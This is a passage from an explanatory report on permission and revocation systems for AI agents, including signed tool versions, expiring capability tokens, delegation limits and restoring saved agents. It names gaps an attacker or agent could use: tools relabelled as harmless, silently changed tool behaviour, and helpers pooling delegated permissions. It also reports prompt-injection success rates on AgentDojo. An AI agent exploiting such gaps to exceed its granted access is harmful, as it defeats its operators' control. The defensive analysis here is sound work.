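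If applications asked users to approve every tool without a safe label, publishers would soon notice missing labels. The study covered 25 applications, and its first search had flagged some harmless tools as possibly destructive. Users would have to approve those tools in 82.6% of tool-application combinations, compared with 32.5% now. A publisher whose harmless tool keeps interrupting people has a good reason to add a label. But the publisher of a destructive tool also has a reason to label it harmless, and users who no longer have to approve anything won't complain.

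### Approving one version of a tool

Under ETDI, a 2025 proposal, a user's approval of a tool ends when the publisher changes the tool's definition. The publisher signs each version of the definition, including the permissions the tool requires. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents that keep information between tasks, describes ETDI as a defense against publishers who silently redefine a tool after users have approved it.

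However, the signature covers only the tool's definition, not what the publisher's server does with a request. If the tool's behavior changes but its definition doesn't, the signature and Ana's approval both remain valid. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) notes that tools can also stop matching their descriptions unintentionally, through ordinary documentation drift.

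Zhou and Zhang suggest comparing the code, the developer's specification and the observed network traffic of successive versions, and having someone review any new disclosure. This would catch some changes that a signature misses. But ETDI also ends approvals after harmless changes, and people who approve nearly every request may not read the new definition.

### Tokens that shrink and run out

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) combines a central policy with permissions that agents carry. When an agent requests a tool, a policy engine checks the request and issues a signed token if the rules allow it. A separate gateway checks the token before forwarding the request to the tool.

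In a sample policy for a bank, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one payment. To get the token, the agent must already have permission to check the balance, and the recipient's name can't come only from an untrusted source, such as a note in a transaction record.

An agent can pass a smaller permission to a helper. Let *b* be the number of calls that the agent's token allows, *e* its expiry time and *d* the number of times that agents may still pass it on. The helper's token has to be for the same action on the same resource, with values b′, e′ and d′ such that

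b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d

Because *d* gets smaller each time, the chain of helpers can't go on forever. The gateway checks every token in the chain, so revoking the first one also disables the rest.

These conditions compare each helper with the agent above it, but they don't limit what several helpers can do together. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent that may buy one item delegates the purchase to two helpers, each with permission to buy one, so together they could buy two. To prevent this, the helpers need a shared record in which each reserves the purchase before making it.

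Expiry partly solves Doe's problem of being unable to disable Smith's copy of a capability. Anyone who copies a 30-second token can use it for at most that long, about a millionth as long as a token that lasts a year. Issuing a token takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, so making tokens last longer would save little time.

But the rule that issues the tokens doesn't expire. If the bank decides to stop using the agent for payments and nobody edits the policy, the engine will keep issuing new 30-second tokens whenever the agent requests them, and the excess permission can last for years.

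A token can also allow more than the policy decision behind it. Zhou and Zhang describe a case where a policy correctly lets an agent send one summary to one person, but the token records only permission to send email. A mail service that receives only the token cannot enforce the limits on what is sent and to whom.

AgentCap includes a program that checks a policy for mistakes before anyone uses the policy. In a customer-service policy with eight permissions, it found that no agent could get permission to delete a customer, because the requirements for that permission conflicted with a ban on holding certain permissions together. If the developers have listed the permissions a task needs, the program can also report that the rules make the task impossible. The same list could help find permissions that no task uses, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao don't report such a check.

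Wrongful denials can have unexpected effects in AgentCap because the engine keeps a trust score for each agent. The score starts at 0.8 by default, and every denial multiplies it by 0.7. Three denials in a row lower it to 0.56, 0.39 and then 0.27, after which the engine revokes all the agent's permissions and isolates the agent. A normal action raises a score of *t* by only 0.01 × (1 − t). The sample payment rule requires a score of at least 0.8, so after one denial the agent would need 79 normal actions before it could send money again. If an outdated rule caused the denial, people would probably notice the blocked payments, but they might blame the agent.

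In tests on AgentDojo, AgentCap reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 45.6% to 5.1% with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and from 33.2% to zero with the newer GPT-5.4. Some of the attacks that still succeeded used gaps in the policy, such as an argument that nobody had marked as sensitive. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies before the tests and didn't change them, so we can learn little about upkeep from the results.

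### Restoring an agent without its old permissions

An agent that runs for weeks may write new tools for itself, and its operators may save its state and restart it later. If the saved state includes the agent's permissions, restoring it could bring back access that someone has since revoked.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software for running such agents that is designed to prevent this. Each permission specifies a resource and the allowed actions, and can have an expiry date and a limit on uses. When someone starts a new agent from a saved copy, the software compares the saved permissions with the current ones and drops any that have expired or been revoked. Agents can pass permissions on to helpers but can't widen them.

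A new tool changes what an agent can ask for, but doesn't give it access to any existing file or service. If the office agent wrote its own tool for sharing files, the tool would go through the same checks as the existing ones. This is safer than the blanket Python approval in the coding example.

The company can also set a ceiling on what an agent may do during a task, whatever permissions it holds. An empty list of allowed outside effects forbids them all, but if an administrator leaves the list out, even by accident, the ceiling doesn't restrict them.

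Zhang reports no unauthorized effects and no wrongful denials in 33 test tasks. As with AgentCap, the tests didn't cover upkeep.

### Work that outlives its approval

Revoking a permission may not stop work already under way. Zhou and Zhang explain that revoking access to a data source blocks future reads but not the use of copies the agent has already made. Only an outside service can cancel a request the agent has already submitted to it, and nobody can recall information that has reached its recipient.

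The time at which a service checks a token can matter more than how long the token lasts. Suppose the office agent, on Monday, schedules an email to Ben for Friday, and Ben leaves the project on Wednesday. If the mail service checks the agent's token only on Monday, it will send the email on Friday, four days after the 30-second token expired. If it requires a valid token on Friday, the agent has to request a new one, and a policy that looks up the current team will deny the request.

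Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues describe one system that rechecks conditions just before a delayed action and stops if they have changed since the approval. In another system, a helper's permissions expire soon after the agent that started it shuts down. Checks like these can interrupt legitimate work. An agent working overnight may need a new approval when nobody is awake to give it, and an administrator who gets tired of failed jobs may start issuing tokens that last a year.

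These systems seem to be exceptions. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues found many ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to revoke them during use, make them expire, or audit whether a permission was still current when an agent acted on it. Of the 435 works they classified, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, 72 with what authorizes an agent to act on it, and 27 with undoing the effects of bad information.

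The researchers ran 15 extra rounds of searches on permissions, deletion and related topics, so the shortage of research on ending permissions probably isn't just a result of where they looked. But the survey covers research, not the products companies use, so it doesn't measure how many agents currently hold old permissions.

### The office agent again

The office agent's three changes from the previous section have different effects when permissions are attached to objects. Suppose the mail service uses AC4A and treats sending someone a message and sending them an attachment as separate actions. Ana lets the agent send messages to herself, Ben and Chloe, and attachments to herself and Ben, which makes five permissions. If the agent tries to email the budget to Ana and Chloe as an attachment, it needs four permissions. AC4A denies the request because the agent lacks permission to send Chloe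 attachments.

| Change | Ana's five permissions in AC4A | Ana's approval of a signed tool version | 30-second tokens from a central policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mail tool gets a new name | They still fit, but the developer has to update the mail service's function | It no longer applies, so Ana has to approve the new version | Old tokens expire, and someone has to correct the policy |
| The file-sharing tool appears | They may cover it, depending on the developer's function | The new tool needs its own approval | The agent gets no token until someone adds a rule |
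| Ben leaves the project | Two permissions remain until Ana removes them | It remains and doesn't mention Ben | Old tokens expire, but new ones depend on the policy's list of the team |
| The project ends | All five remain | It remains | Old tokens expire, but the policy's rules remain |

Under the central policy, renaming the mail tool disabled the ban on attachments, so the agent could send Chloe the budget. Ana's permissions don't have this weakness, because AC4A denies anything nobody has granted and there is no separate ban to update. But this also means the company can't add a ban that overrides what Ana grants, so if she lets the agent send Chloe attachments, it can send the budget.

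What the file-sharing tool allows depends on its developer's judgment. The agent can't use the tool to give Chloe the budget if the developer treats sharing a link as sending an attachment, but the agent can if the function requires only permission to read the file.

Ben's departure is the hardest change to handle with Ana's permissions. The central rule needed no edit because it looked up the team in the staff directory. Ana probably knows that Ben has left, but nothing prompts her to remove the two permissions, just as nothing prompted Nadia to remove the designer from the exhibition folder. AC4A also treats an address as plain text, so a new employee who gets Ben's old address could receive the budget.
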